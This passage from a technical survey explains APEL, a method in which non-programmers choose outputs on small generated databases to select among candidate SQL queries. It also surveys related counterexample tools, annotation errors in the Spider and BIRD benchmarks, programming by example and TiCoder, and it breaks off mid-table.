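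The last row of the table shows the highest accuracy possible when choosing among Codex's 16 candidates. It falls short of 100% because none of the candidates was correct for 6% of the requests. APEL gained 19 of the 22 points between Codex's first choice and this limit, so better questions could add only three more. Keeping 32 candidates instead of 16 would raise the limit by just one point.

An annotator who sees that every output is wrong can choose "none of the above", but APEL can't use that answer. If the options include every candidate's output, the answer is equally unlikely under every candidate, so the update doesn't change their probabilities. In the example, these would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the faulty query would still rank first. A system for real users would do better to respond by asking the model for new candidates.

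APEL also can't choose between two queries that always return the same output when one of them is much slower.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the simulation with regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some pieces of text and reject others. Websites use them to check whether an email address is valid, for example. The pattern GPT-4 produced most often was correct 64% of the time, and at least one of its top ten was correct 77% of the time. After at most three questions about whether the pattern should accept a given text, APEL reached the full 77%. A simpler method, which only tried texts that the leading pattern accepts, reached 68% and used texts more than twice as long.

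### Earlier uses of small counterexamples

APEL combines two older lines of research. In programming by example, the user supplies inputs with the desired outputs, and the computer searches for a program that fits them. Researchers had applied this method to spreadsheets by 2011. With APEL, the user doesn't have to invent the inputs. Panupong Pasupat and Percy Liang had already removed that need in 2016, when they asked non-programmers to choose the right output on computer-generated tables. According to Zhong and colleagues, that work covered only single tables and did not try to keep the questions simple.

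The other line of research came from teaching SQL. When a student's query and the teacher's query return different results on a large database, it can be hard to see why. *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (2019) defines the problem of finding the smallest part of the database on which the two still differ. This work inspired APEL's deletion step. The paper's algorithm provably finds the smallest counterexample, but only for a restricted class of queries, and it can't optimize information gain. Duke University used the idea to build RATest, a teaching tool that shows students a few records their query gets wrong without revealing the teacher's query.

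A single counterexample shows only one way a query can fail. *Understanding Queries by Conditional Instances* (2022) describes a method that covers the different ways with a set of abstract examples, in which conditions replace some of the values. In one case, the examples showed that a student's query about drinkers, bars and beers fails if someone visits a bar that serves no beer, whether or not that person likes any beer.

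The teaching tools compare a student's query with one known to be right. APEL has up to 16 candidates and no query known to be right to compare them with, so it needs priors and a measure of information. Lahiri and colleagues worked on a similar approach for Python at about the same time, which a later section covers.

### Faster searches and stronger guarantees

More recent tools find distinguishing databases much faster than APEL, although they usually compare only two queries and don't have to make the result readable. SpotIt, which Klopfenstein and colleagues used to re-score systems on BIRD, uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. SpotIt gives the solver a database whose cells are unknown and the condition that the two queries return different results. If one query selects numbers above 1 and the other selects numbers above 2, a table with one row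 is enough, and the solver fills in a 2. SpotIt tries one row per table, then two, and so on up to five. It took less than four seconds on average when it found a difference.

A search limited to two rows per table can produce the two Alices, but it would find no difference between the student-matching and repeating queries, because that difference takes four ownership records, two for each Bob. SQLution, the checker in *Bound to be Complete*, is proven to find a difference whenever one exists within its row limit, provided that it supports the queries' features and the solver can handle the resulting conditions. The limit applies to distinct rows, so a record that occurs a thousand times counts once.

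SQLWitness, the tool in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, again uses random databases, but fills them from a very small pool of values. For whole numbers, the pool starts with 0, 1 and an empty value. If a query mentions the age 20, the tool adds 19, 20 and 21, because errors often occur at such boundaries. Across 26,665 pairs of queries, it took an average of 0.12 seconds per pair and found differences in more pairs than any of the four rival tools. It isn't guaranteed to find every difference, and it missed one that appeared only for negative longitudes because its pool contained no negative numbers.

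Such tables would often be useless to a non-expert reviewer. SQLWitness matches values to columns only by data type, so for the pet queries it could easily create a student whose first name is "dog". Using a small pool of values makes it likely that students will share a name, but someone would have to make the school data plausible before showing it to an annotator.

SQLWitness also runs the queries on the actual database software instead of reasoning about them. This matters because two queries can be equivalent on one database system but not on another. For employees aged 20 and 21, SQL's built-in average returns 20.5 on both SQLite and MySQL, two common systems. Dividing the sum of the ages by their number also returns 20.5 on MySQL, but it returns 20 on SQLite, which drops the fraction. A tool with one fixed model of SQL can therefore be wrong about whether the two queries are equivalent.

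A proof that two candidates are equivalent would save the annotator a pointless question. A tool called QED can prove full equivalence for some queries, but it can't produce a counterexample when the proof fails. *SeQLean* (2026) presents a system that can search for counterexamples and then make them smaller. The system is built in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For example, if one query returns only employees who manage a department in a certain location and the other returns all employees, the counterexample is a database with one employee and no departments.

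### Letting a model answer the question

Other researchers keep the small database but replace the person with a language model. It matters whether the queries are actually run. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a test in which asking a model to imagine a database that would show a query to be wrong led it to reject about 32% of the correct queries.

*DPC* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a tiny database on which to compare the two most common candidates. If both queries return the same output, the model writes another database. The model then answers the original question on the tiny database with a program in Python, a language it may handle better than SQL, and the method chooses the query whose output is closer to the program's. On BIRD, this raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 51.2% with a majority vote to 53.4%. The five candidates included a correct query for 58.8%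 of the questions, so the method achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. The same model family writes the queries and the Python program, so a misreading of the request can affect both.

The ceiling depends on how varied the candidates are, as well as how accurate. In the same experiments, a random pick from GPT-5's candidates was right 46.0% of the time, compared with 37.0% for a much smaller Qwen model. Yet Qwen's five candidates included a correct one slightly more often, 57.6% of the time compared with 56.4%, presumably because they differed more from each other. Errors in BIRD's answer key make all these figures less certain.

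In *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances*, Kikot, Shulgin and Xu (2026) argue against inventing databases to choose between candidate queries, because invented data doesn't reflect rules that nobody wrote down. In one example, the request is to count certain bank accounts in East Bohemia, and the two candidates differ only in whether the region's name starts with a capital letter. An invented database could contain either spelling and make either query look right. The real database has "east Bohemia", so when the queries are run on just two of its records, one for an account and one for its district, the correct query counts one account and the other counts none. APEL's copied values would help here too, but copying values one at a time does not preserve connections between columns, such as the one between age and date of birth.

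Their search found a small database that separated the two queries for 95% of the pairs it tried, although some queries were too complex for the software to process. The search works only if the candidates return different outputs on the real data, so it could not expose the name-matching query at a school where no two people share a name yet.

The weak point was the model that read the small database. In one case it had to find women who had both a credit card and a loan. Only one of the two women had a card, but the model listed both in 23% to 35% of its attempts, depending on the format of the tables. Kikot and colleagues call these errors the bottleneck of their method, and reduce them by asking the model three times and taking the majority answer.

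*Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) keeps the user involved and applies APEL's measure to the request itself, treating the candidate queries as different readings of an ambiguous question. This works better for underspecified requests than for coding mistakes like the one in the name-matching query.

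## APEL with real annotators, and the errors it found in expert labels

Zhong and colleagues also tested APEL with 11 university students, because people, unlike a simulated user, misread tables and get bored. None had used SQL, and none had or was working towards a computer science degree. The students labelled 240 of the Spider requests from the simulation, chosen at random but balanced across subject areas.

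Each student watched a 12-minute video that explained the task and how tables refer to one another, then worked through one or more batches of 30 requests. A batch took one to two hours and paid $15, plus a bonus of $5 if more than 85% of the answers matched the researchers' key, or $10 if more than 95% did. The students completed 20 batches, so an average of 2.5 students examined each request. They answered an average of 1.84 questions per request, about databases with roughly 8 records.

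When a student pointed at a value, the interface highlighted it wherever else it appeared, which made it easier to follow an ID number from one table to another. Students could also merge linked tables or hide irrelevant ones. They had four minutes per question.

The students also had help that an ordinary reviewer would lack. The video warned that two people can have the same name, the fact that reveals the error in the name-matching query. If a student's last answer on a request disagreed with Spider's expert query, the program prompted them to explain why they had not chosen that query's output. They could no longer change that answer, but they may have learned how Spider's experts tended to read such requests.

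### Results

The table gives accuracy in percent against a corrected answer key, by Spider's grades of difficulty:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's most common query | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| APEL with one student | 75 | 71 | 65 | 49 | 67 |
| APEL with all students | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Spider's expert labels | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| Correct query among the 16 | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

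The students raised accuracy from 59% to 75%, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. They helped most on the hard requests, where Codex's first choice was usually wrong but a correct query was nearly always among its candidates. On easy requests, relying on a single student was slightly worse than accepting Codex's first choice, partly because the one-student version eliminates every candidate that the student's answers contradict, so one mistake can remove the correct query.

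Codex's 59% is well below the 72% it scored on Spider's whole development set, mainly because the two scores use different answer keys. Its prompts contained solved examples from Spider, so it probably copied some habits that count as mistakes under the new key.

With perfect answers, APEL could have reached at most 88%. The students gained 16 of the 29 points between Codex's first choice and this limit, while the simulated user had gained 19 of 22. The students' mistakes presumably explain most of the shortfall, since they chose the correct option only 72% of the time. Some requests needed tedious arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. Others were vague, such as one that asked how many friends Kyle has when the table contained two Kyles. Some students said the work was boring and they would not want to do it again.

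The study's design also wasted some of the students' effort. APEL chose each student's questions without using other students' answers, so everyone who examined a request got the same first question. Outside the study, APEL could ask later students about whatever earlier ones had left unclear.

### Combining answers that are often wrong

After the study, Zhong and colleagues replaced APEL's fixed 0.3 chance of a random answer with an estimate for each student and subject area:

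```
P(random answer) = σ(α_a + β_d + b)
```

Here α_a is higher for a less reliable annotator *a*, β_d is higher for a more confusing subject area *d*, and *b* is the same for everyone. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

The difficulty is to estimate these values without knowing which answers were right. Zhong and colleagues chose the values that make all the recorded answers, taken together, as probable as possible. In symbols, they maximized

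```
L = Σ_u log Σ_s p0(s) × Π_t p(r_t | a_t, s(i_t))
```

For each request *u*, the formula takes each candidate query *s* and multiplies together the probabilities of all the answers students gave about the request if *s* were correct. It weights each product by the candidate's prior, *p0*(*s*), and adds up the results. One way to maximize *L* is to alternate between calculating how likely each candidate is under the current error rates and adjusting the error rates to fit those probabilities. Students who often agree with the others and with Codex end up with low error rates.

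Suppose two students see the three-row school from the cat-and-dog example. Only the faulty name-matching query and the student-matching query are left, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. One student chooses "Alice and Bob", which supports the name-matching query, and the other chooses "Bob", which supports the student-matching query. If the students are equally reliable, their answers cancel out and the probabilities don't change. But suppose the first student answers at random half the time and the second only a tenth of the time. With three options, the first answer multiplies the odds in favour of the name-matching query by 4, and the second divides them by 28. The student-matching query then has a probability of 0.82.

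People can agree and still be wrong, which weakens this method. Two students who overlook the same word make each other look reliable, and a student who misreads a request the same way Codex does also looks reliable. With an average of 2.5 students per request, there are also few answers to compare. The estimates were only moderately good. When one answer was right and another wrong, the right one received the higher trustworthiness estimate about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

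### Did the students match the experts?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the non-programmers were as accurate as Spider's database experts, since both scored 75%. But the experts were ten points ahead on easy requests, and the non-programmers were ten points ahead on hard ones. Each level had 60 requests on average, so these gaps amount to about six requests each and may be due to chance. The overall tie may be due to chance too, since a true difference of five points in either direction could easily go undetected with 240 requests.

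The expert labels also came from students. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Spider* that 11 computer science students wrote and reviewed all the questions and queries. A second student checked each query, native English speakers edited the questions, and the most experienced annotator did a final review. The students had no model to suggest queries, whereas APEL started from 16 candidate queries, the top one of which was already right 59% of the time. Nobody tested how well the experts would have done with similar suggestions.

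The comparison also depends on the answer key, which two of the APEL researchers produced using APEL itself. They answered its questions for all 240 requests and settled their disagreements by discussion. When their answer differed from the output of Spider's query, they looked more closely and corrected the query if they thought their answer was strictly better. They changed 61 of the 240 labels, and the experts' score of 75% is the share they left unchanged.

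This procedure may have favored the experts, because the researchers kept Spider's query whenever a request was ambiguous and could not catch errors that none of APEL's databases revealed. It may also have favored APEL, because the researchers had designed the method they were testing and judged the same sort of small tables as the students did. An answer key written by SQL experts who had never seen APEL would have made the comparison more convincing, although Spider's corresponding author, Tao Yu, endorsed the corrections.

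Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether non-programmers' labels are cheaper. Labeling with APEL does not appear to take much less time than expert labeling. Twenty batches of one to two hours each work out to 5 to 10 minutes per request. Yu and colleagues needed about 1,000 hours to collect databases, write 10,181 questions and label them with 5,693 different queries, or about 6 minutes per question and 10 per query. APEL would therefore have to save money through lower wages or fewer people per request.

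### What the experts got wrong

Many of the errors in Spider's labels resemble the name-matching query, in that they show up only on certain data. One request asks who the youngest person is, and Spider's query sorts people by age and returns the first name:

```
SELECT NAME FROM PEOPLE ORDER BY AGE LIMIT 1
```

Take this table:

| Name | Age |
|---|---|
| Ana | 19 |
| Ben | 19 |
| Cara | 24 |
| Dev | (empty) |

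Ana and Ben are tied for youngest, but the query can return only one name. On SQLite, the database system that Spider uses, it returns Dev, whose age is missing, because SQLite sorts empty cells before numbers. Without Dev, the query returns either Ana or Ben. Zhong and colleagues report that people prefer a query that returns everyone tied for the lowest age, and want queries to skip empty cells.

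Another request is for the names of singers and the number of concerts each has given. Suppose Joe has given two concerts and Rose none. Spider's query uses an inner join, which matches singers to their concert records and drops any singer without one, so it returns only Joe, with 2. A left join keeps every singer, so it can return Rose with 0. Someone reading an explanation of Spider's query might not notice that it leaves Rose out, and Virk and Liu's participants were worse at noticing missing steps than wrong ones. APEL shows the two outputs side by side, which makes Rose's absence obvious.

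Some requests can't be answered from the database. For example, one table lists orchestras, the year each was founded, and the company that records it, and the request is for the recording company that was founded earliest. Spider's query finds the oldest orchestra and returns its recording company, which looks plausible but answers a different question. The right response is that the database doesn't have enough information. Neither Spider nor APEL allowed for that response, but one student pointed out the problem in a free-text comment.

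Some of the other corrections are more debatable. For a request to count the countries whose form of government is a republic, Spider's query looks for exactly "Republic" and so misses "Federal Republic". Zhong and colleagues count this as an error. That makes sense if the person wants to know how many countries are republics, but someone tallying the categories in the table might want the exact match. The youngest-person query is also easier to excuse than the missing singer, because the request is in the singular and the Spider team deliberately favoured short, plausible queries that models of the time could learn. Still, if two people tie, a query that picks one arbitrarily could mislead the user. The paper lists these kinds of error without counting them, so it is unclear how many of the 61 corrections a reasonable person might dispute.

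Ambiguous requests also affected the students' scores. One request was for properties that are "either houses or apartments with more than 1 room", which may or may not include one-room houses. In the video, students were told to report such problems but still make their best guess. The answer key kept Spider's reading, so students who chose another sensible reading were marked wrong.

### Later audits of expert labels

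Newer collections have at least as many errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* describes an audit in which an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 tested each label by running its own queries on the database and wrote a report. Two researchers independently checked every label the agent flagged as wrong or ambiguous, and all four authors discussed the cases where the two disagreed. They also looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database, and included errors from an earlier audit by a team at Arcwise.

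They found errors in 263 of 498 examples from BIRD (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 examples with public answers in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%), part of Spider's harder successor. These figures count ambiguous questions as errors. Not counting them as errors lowers the rates to 37% in BIRD (185 of 498) and 48% in Spider 2.0-Snow.

More than half of the faulty examples in each collection involved a misunderstanding of the database. Others involved ignorance of the subject. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the annotator used the figure for "K-12", which includes kindergarten. Another annotator left out Formula 1 drivers who finished one or more laps behind the winner. A teacher or a racing fan could correct these mistakes without knowing any SQL if someone told them what the query counts.

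The agent flagged 274 BIRD examples, and the researchers rejected 46 of these as false alarms. They concentrated on the flagged examples, so they may have missed other errors. They also read the agent's argument before deciding, which could have swayed them. However, Arcwise's experts had already found 161 faulty examples by hand, about a third of the collection. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that two of its authors inspected Arcwise's corrections and considered them sound.

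A label is especially suspect when many systems disagree with it in the same way. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 36 BIRD questions where all ten systems passed the official test but their queries returned different results from the gold query on some other database. The gold query was faulty in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in 2.

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) uses such disagreements to audit labels automatically. Four models from different providers each write a query for the same question. It compares the outputs and structure of these queries with those of the gold query, and checks for cues such as whether a "how many" question leads to a count. Like APEL's model of the students, it uses patterns of agreement, without known answers, to estimate how much to trust each source of evidence. If each model were right 65% of the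 time and their errors were independent, all four would agree on a wrong answer at most 1.5% of the time. Real models share some mistakes, so the true figure is probably higher.

On 298 BIRD examples that the researchers had checked by hand, the system scored 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. A simple majority vote of the four models scored 0.89, so most of the system's success comes from having several models. On the full development sets, it estimates error rates of about 37% for BIRD and 27% for Spider. The Spider figure is close to the 25% that Zhong and colleagues found with APEL.

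Correcting the labels by hand is slow and misses errors. BIRD's maintainers released a revised development set in November 2025, after a review by five PhD students and engineers from industry. Zhou and colleagues had found 68 errors in a random sample of 200 examples, and 47 of them remained after the revision. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes another effort, which took 15 days to correct 412 examples. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), Zhu, Choi and their colleagues corrected 61% of about 2,500 examples drawn at random from BIRD's training set.

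| Source | Examples | Who decided | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 240 from Spider | Two researchers using APEL | 25% |
| *Pervasive Annotation Errors* | 498 from BIRD | SQL experts, after an AI agent's report | 53% |
| *Pervasive Annotation Errors* | 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow | SQL experts, after an AI agent's report | 63% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 from BIRD | Researchers by hand | 34% |
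| *MCI-SQL* | 1,534 from BIRD | Annotators in three stages | 27% |
| Zhu and Choi | About 2,500 from BIRD's training set | SQL experts, after an AI review | 61% |

The rates differ so much partly because the audits define errors differently. Zhong and colleagues did not count ambiguous requests as errors, while the two audits with the highest rates also counted faults in the wording of the question and in the accompanying background notes.

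Errors on this scale can change which system looks best. *Pervasive Annotation Errors* sampled 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected 48 of them, and re-scored 16 text-to-SQL systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while another fell from second to eleventh. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For 12 questions, correcting only the gold query changed CHESS's mark from wrong to right. In 5 of these, the human annotator had counted duplicates and CHESS hadn't.

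In six cases, the researchers also had to add records to the database, because wrong queries would otherwise have returned the same results as the corrected ones. One gold query looked for the slowest lap in a column that stores times as text. Text sorts character by character, so an 11-minute lap counts as faster than a 2-minute one. No lap in the original data revealed the mistake, so the researchers added an 11-minute lap by hand, which served as a distinguishing input.

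With a sample of only 100 questions, some systems would have swapped places by chance. But Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the full development set. At their estimated rate of label errors, a gap of about five points or less between two systems is not reliable evidence that one is better, and the leading system is not clearly ahead of the next 20.

### Training on corrected labels

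Zhong and colleagues did not train a model on APEL's labels, but Zhu and Choi tested the effect of training on labels that experts had corrected. An AI reviewer flagged likely errors, and SQL experts then worked through each example in two to four independent rounds. Their checklist includes the correct handling of ties, duplicates and missing values, so it covers several of the faults that APEL had exposed in Spider. Zhu and Choi trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, by rewarding queries that returned the same result as the label. Across four test collections, its accuracy was 11% to 16% higher than after training on BIRD's original data.

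Correcting labels can therefore be well worth the effort, but APEL's labels might not help as much, because a quarter of them were still wrong. For 12% of the requests, none of Codex's candidates was correct, so APEL would have returned a wrong query however carefully the students answered. A model trained on those labels would learn Codex's mistakes. Zhong and colleagues suggest training on all the candidates, weighted by their final probabilities, instead of only on the most likely one. That would reduce the influence of doubtful labels, but the training data would still lack a correct query for those 12% of requests.

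## When people write the examples themselves

Unlike APEL, ordinary programming by example relies on users to invent the inputs as well as give the correct outputs. Many office workers have used this method through Excel's Flash Fill feature. If someone types "A.M. Turing" next to "Alan Mathison Turing", Flash Fill can shorten the other names in the column in the same way. Microsoft introduced the feature in Office 2013, and *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method behind it.

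Writing examples suits non-expert reviewers because it takes no code, and a computer can use each example to test any candidate program. But the reviewer has to think of the inputs that matter, such as a school with two students called Alice.

### What makes a set of examples sufficient

Suppose a user wants a program that returns the largest number in a list, and gives the example that 1, 2, 3 should return 3. A program that returns the last number fits this equally well. Adding the example that 3, 1, 2 should return 3 rules out "last number", but some other programs still fit:

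| Program | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 9, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Last number | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Third number | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| How many numbers there are | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Always 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second number | 2 | 1 | 9 |

A program that counts the numbers in a list fits both examples because both lists happen to contain three numbers. The list 4, 9, 2, 5 rules out both that program and the one that always returns 3.

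If *H* is the set of programs the system considers and *E* is the set of examples, the programs still in the running are

```
V(E) = { h in H : h(x) = y for every example (x, y) in E }
```

and *E* is sufficient if all of them are semantically equivalent to the intended program.

The number of examples needed therefore depends on *H*. If the system considers only "largest" and "last", the list 3, 1, 2 is enough. If it considers the first five programs in the table, 4, 9, 2, 5 is enough. If it also considers "second number", that list is no longer enough, because 9 is both the largest and the second number, and the user must add one of the other lists. Considering more programs can only increase the number of examples needed.

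In a general-purpose language such as Python, no finite set of examples is sufficient in this strict sense, because a program can store the examples and return 0 for every other input. Language models sometimes write such programs. In *The First Prompt Counts the Most!* (2024), Fu, Li and colleagues gave Llama 2 three examples of adding 17 to a number, and it wrote a program that recognized those three inputs and returned 0 for any other.

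Systems for programming by example usually avoid this by considering only programs in a small language designed for the task. Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues call this a key strategy in the field in *FlashFill++*. The systems can also rank the programs that fit the examples, typically putting simple ones first. The user then only needs to give enough examples for the intended program to rank first.

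Near misses often make the most useful examples. Fu and colleagues describe a program that checks whether the third of three numbers is the sum of the other two. Suppose the user labels (1, 2, 3) as true, and (10, 5, 2) and (5, 2, 3) as false. These examples also fit programs that check whether the numbers increase, whether the first number is 1, or whether the first two add up to at most the third. Adding the near miss (1, 2, 5) as false rules out all three.

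### Teaching six simple programs

In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested whether people write sufficient examples without guidance. They recruited 39 people by email, 14 of whom had no background in computer science. Participants read short descriptions of six programs that work on lists of numbers and wrote up to ten examples for each. The instructions asked them to give as few examples as they thought a computer would need, with the most informative first. Participants got no feedback on whether their examples worked.

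The researchers gave each person's examples, without the descriptions, to five systems. Three of them, Popper, Metagol and Aleph, search for logical rules that fit the examples. The other two were HL, a probabilistic system designed to imitate human learning, and a small version of the language model DeepSeek-Coder-V2. For comparison, the researchers also gave the systems random examples and a set written by an expert, a postgraduate researcher who knew how the systems worked.

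They tested the resulting programs on 2,000 new examples and kept the score of the best of the five systems. A system that has learned nothing useful scores 50%. The expert's examples led to 100% for all six programs. The table shows the participants' average scores in percent:

| Program | No computer science background | Computer science background |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last number | 89 | 93 |
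| Count the numbers | 100 | 94 |
| Add a number to the end | 95 | 95 |
| Return the largest number | 96 | 79 |
| Remove the first *k* numbers | 92 | 66 |
| Check whether the list is in ascending order | 85 | 74 |

Most sets of examples led to a score of either 100% or 50%, so the averages mainly reflect how many people failed outright. For finding the largest number, the 96% average would result if 13 of the 14 people without a computer science background succeeded completely and one failed. For removing the first *k* numbers, the other group's 66% average suggests that about two thirds of its members failed.

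Hocquette and colleagues conclude that human examples are typically insufficient. This is clearly true for checking the order of a list, where none of the 14 people without a computer science background and only 3 of the other 25 reached 100%. But for most of the other programs, most people without that background probably wrote sufficient examples. The scores also overstate how well a user would do in practice, because a user with programs from five systems would not know which one was best.

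### What the examples left out

The participants failed because their examples were too simple and too similar, not because they wrote too few. For the program that finds the largest number in a list, they wrote nearly seven examples on average, while the expert wrote three. But at least three quarters of the participants' lists had fewer than seven numbers, while the expert's lists had 0, 12 and 14.

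Short lists make accidental patterns more likely. One participant illustrated "last number" with two lists of four numbers, and a system learned to return the fourth number. The expert used a list of six numbers. "Return the sixth number" also fits that list, but is more complicated to express than "return the last number", so the system chose the right program.

Small numbers caused similar problems. One participant gave three sorted lists that began with 1, 1 and 0, and an unsorted list that began with 3, and a system learned that a list is sorted if its first number is less than 2. Another participant gave [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] as sorted lists and the same lists backwards as unsorted ones. A system learned from these examples to compare only the first two numbers.

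Neither participant included an almost sorted list. The unsorted list 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 would have ruled out both wrong programs. The expert included an almost sorted list of eight numbers, with only one pair out of order.

Some participants also gave wrong outputs, for example by keeping the first *k* numbers instead of removing them. Excluding these examples raised only a few of the average scores.

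### Programming experience and random examples

People with a computer science background did no better overall. They often included the empty list, a special case that programmers learn to check, but their average was lower for four of the six programs. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Once the researchers excluded wrong examples, people without the background did significantly better on the program that removes the first *k* numbers, with 99% against 69%. With six comparisons, that difference could be due to chance, and the groups were so small that the study could have missed a real advantage for either side. People with the background spent less time on the survey, 21 minutes on average compared with 36.

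Hocquette and colleagues suggest that understanding how the system learns may help more. The expert had this understanding, but one expert is too few to tell whether it helped.

Random examples worked at least as well as human ones. With only two examples per program, the systems did significantly better with random lists of up to 100 numbers than with either group's lists. With all the examples, the only significant difference was between the computer science group's lists and random lists of about the same length as the participants' own. However, the random examples came with correct outputs, which are easy to get only for someone who already has the right program. Without it, a reviewer would have to do tedious work by hand, such as finding the largest of 80 random numbers.

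### Examples as instructions to a language model

People usually give a language model a description as well as examples. The model has also learned from a great deal of existing code what a program is likely to be for. It would need no examples for a description like "return the largest number".

These expectations also affect which examples are enough. The expert taught "last number" with examples in which the program should return 100 for the list 72, 88, 23, 92, 63, 100 and nothing for an empty list. But 100 is also the largest number in the list, and when DeepSeek-Coder received these examples without a description, it wrote a Python program that returns the largest number. Only one of the five systems learned all six programs perfectly from the expert's examples.

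More capable models also have trouble when they get only examples. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) found that models were not effective at such tasks without extra training on similar problems. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini ten examples for each of 1,114 Python functions, once with the function's real name and once with a neutral one. The model's first program fitted all ten examples in 67.6% of cases, but only 38.9% of the programs also passed a stricter check, in which testing tools searched for inputs where the program and the original function differed.

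About 47% of the wrong programs fitted all ten examples, so a reviewer who accepted every program that fitted would have that false positive rate. Newer models would probably write fewer programs that contradict the examples, but when several programs fit, even a perfect programmer can only guess which one the user meant.

A description makes that guess much easier. Fu and colleagues tested small models on 172 tasks. With random examples alone, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 16% of attempts. Starting with ten examples instead of three did not help, although the researchers kept adding examples that its programs got wrong. With an English description and a few examples chosen by people, it succeeded in 84% of attempts. This may overstate the benefit, because most of the tasks came from a well-known benchmark whose solutions the model may have seen in training. Still, even imprecise and fragmentary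 descriptions helped considerably. In the full version of the test by Wei and colleagues, where models could request more examples and correct their programs, simply showing o3-mini the function's real name raised its success rate from 52.7% to 59.5%.

A model's expectations can also mislead it. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) had models write programs to rearrange tables, mostly from examples alone. GPT-4o scored about 80% on a measure that gives partial credit, against 57% and 47% for two older systems built for such work. But in one task, where the program had to collect the last entry of every row into a single row, another column in the example happened to contain 1, 2, 3, 4, and GPT-4o's program used these numbers as positions. It crashed on a table where the column contained 2, 4, 6, 8, 9. An example with a gap in the numbers would have ruled out this program, but the user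 would have had to foresee the misreading to think of including one.

None of these experiments with language models tested examples written by non-experts. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o write the inputs, Fu and colleagues drew theirs at random, and Zhang and Park used existing collections. It is therefore unclear how much a few examples from an ordinary user would add to a good description.

Users' own examples would probably help most where the description is ambiguous. "Ascending order" leaves unclear whether a list may contain repeated numbers. The participant who gave 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 as a sorted list showed that it may, although the same examples failed to teach the rest of the program. For Lahiri's instruction to remove duplicates, an example without duplicates would be useless, but the output for 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 would show what the user wants. However, the user has to notice the ambiguity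 first, and Virk and Liu's participants overlooked a similar one in "within reasonable ranges".

A system can make up for some of this by considering why the user chose an example. Someone who wants to count the numbers in a list would be unlikely to choose 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as examples, so "largest number" is the better guess. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) cites several systems that apply such reasoning to programming by example.

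Other systems ask the user to respond to questions or cases instead of inventing more examples. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes a woman who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. In her one example photo she is blonde and smiling, so a program that fits it might leave every smiling face unblurred. The system asks her a multiple-choice question about how the programs that fit the photo differ. In *ValiAssist* (2026), a programming teacher revises AI-written feedback on one student's program, and the system infers a rule for when the same revision should apply to other students. One revision could fit several rules, so the teacher then inspects the cases where the revision would apply.

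## Approving or rejecting generated tests: TiCoder

The people in Hocquette and colleagues' study mostly knew what each program should return, but they chose inputs for which too many wrong programs also returned the right output. In TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft, the language model chooses the inputs. It writes several programs and several tests for a request, and the user only has to judge whether a test is right. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues introduced the method for Python in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tried it out on programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024).

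### How TiCoder chooses a question

1. The model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and the output the model expects.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly.
4. The user answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined". The last answer is for inputs the program was never meant to handle, such as −4 for a program that calculates square roots.
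5. After "pass", TiCoder removes every program that returns a different output. After "fail", it removes every program that returns the output shown. After "undefined", it removes nothing.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 up to a set number of times. It then lists the remaining programs, starting with those that pass most of the model's tests, along with the tests the user approved.

The score that decides which test comes next is

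```
s(t) = min(|G+|, |G−|) / max(|G+|, |G−|)
```

where G+ is the set of remaining programs that pass test *t* and G− the set that fail it. Programs that crash on the input don't count, and the score is 0 if both sets are empty. A score of 1 means an even split, so either answer removes half of the programs counted. A score of 0 means that all of them agree, so the answer cannot help to choose between them.

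Fakhoury and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a function that returns true if a text consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The model has written three programs. Program 1 wrongly accepts a capital letter at the start, program 2 wrongly accepts more than two sequences, and program 3 is correct. The inputs below fit the paper's pattern of passes and failures if program 1 also accepts extra sequences:

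| Test | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello_world" gives true | pass | fail | fail | 1/2 |
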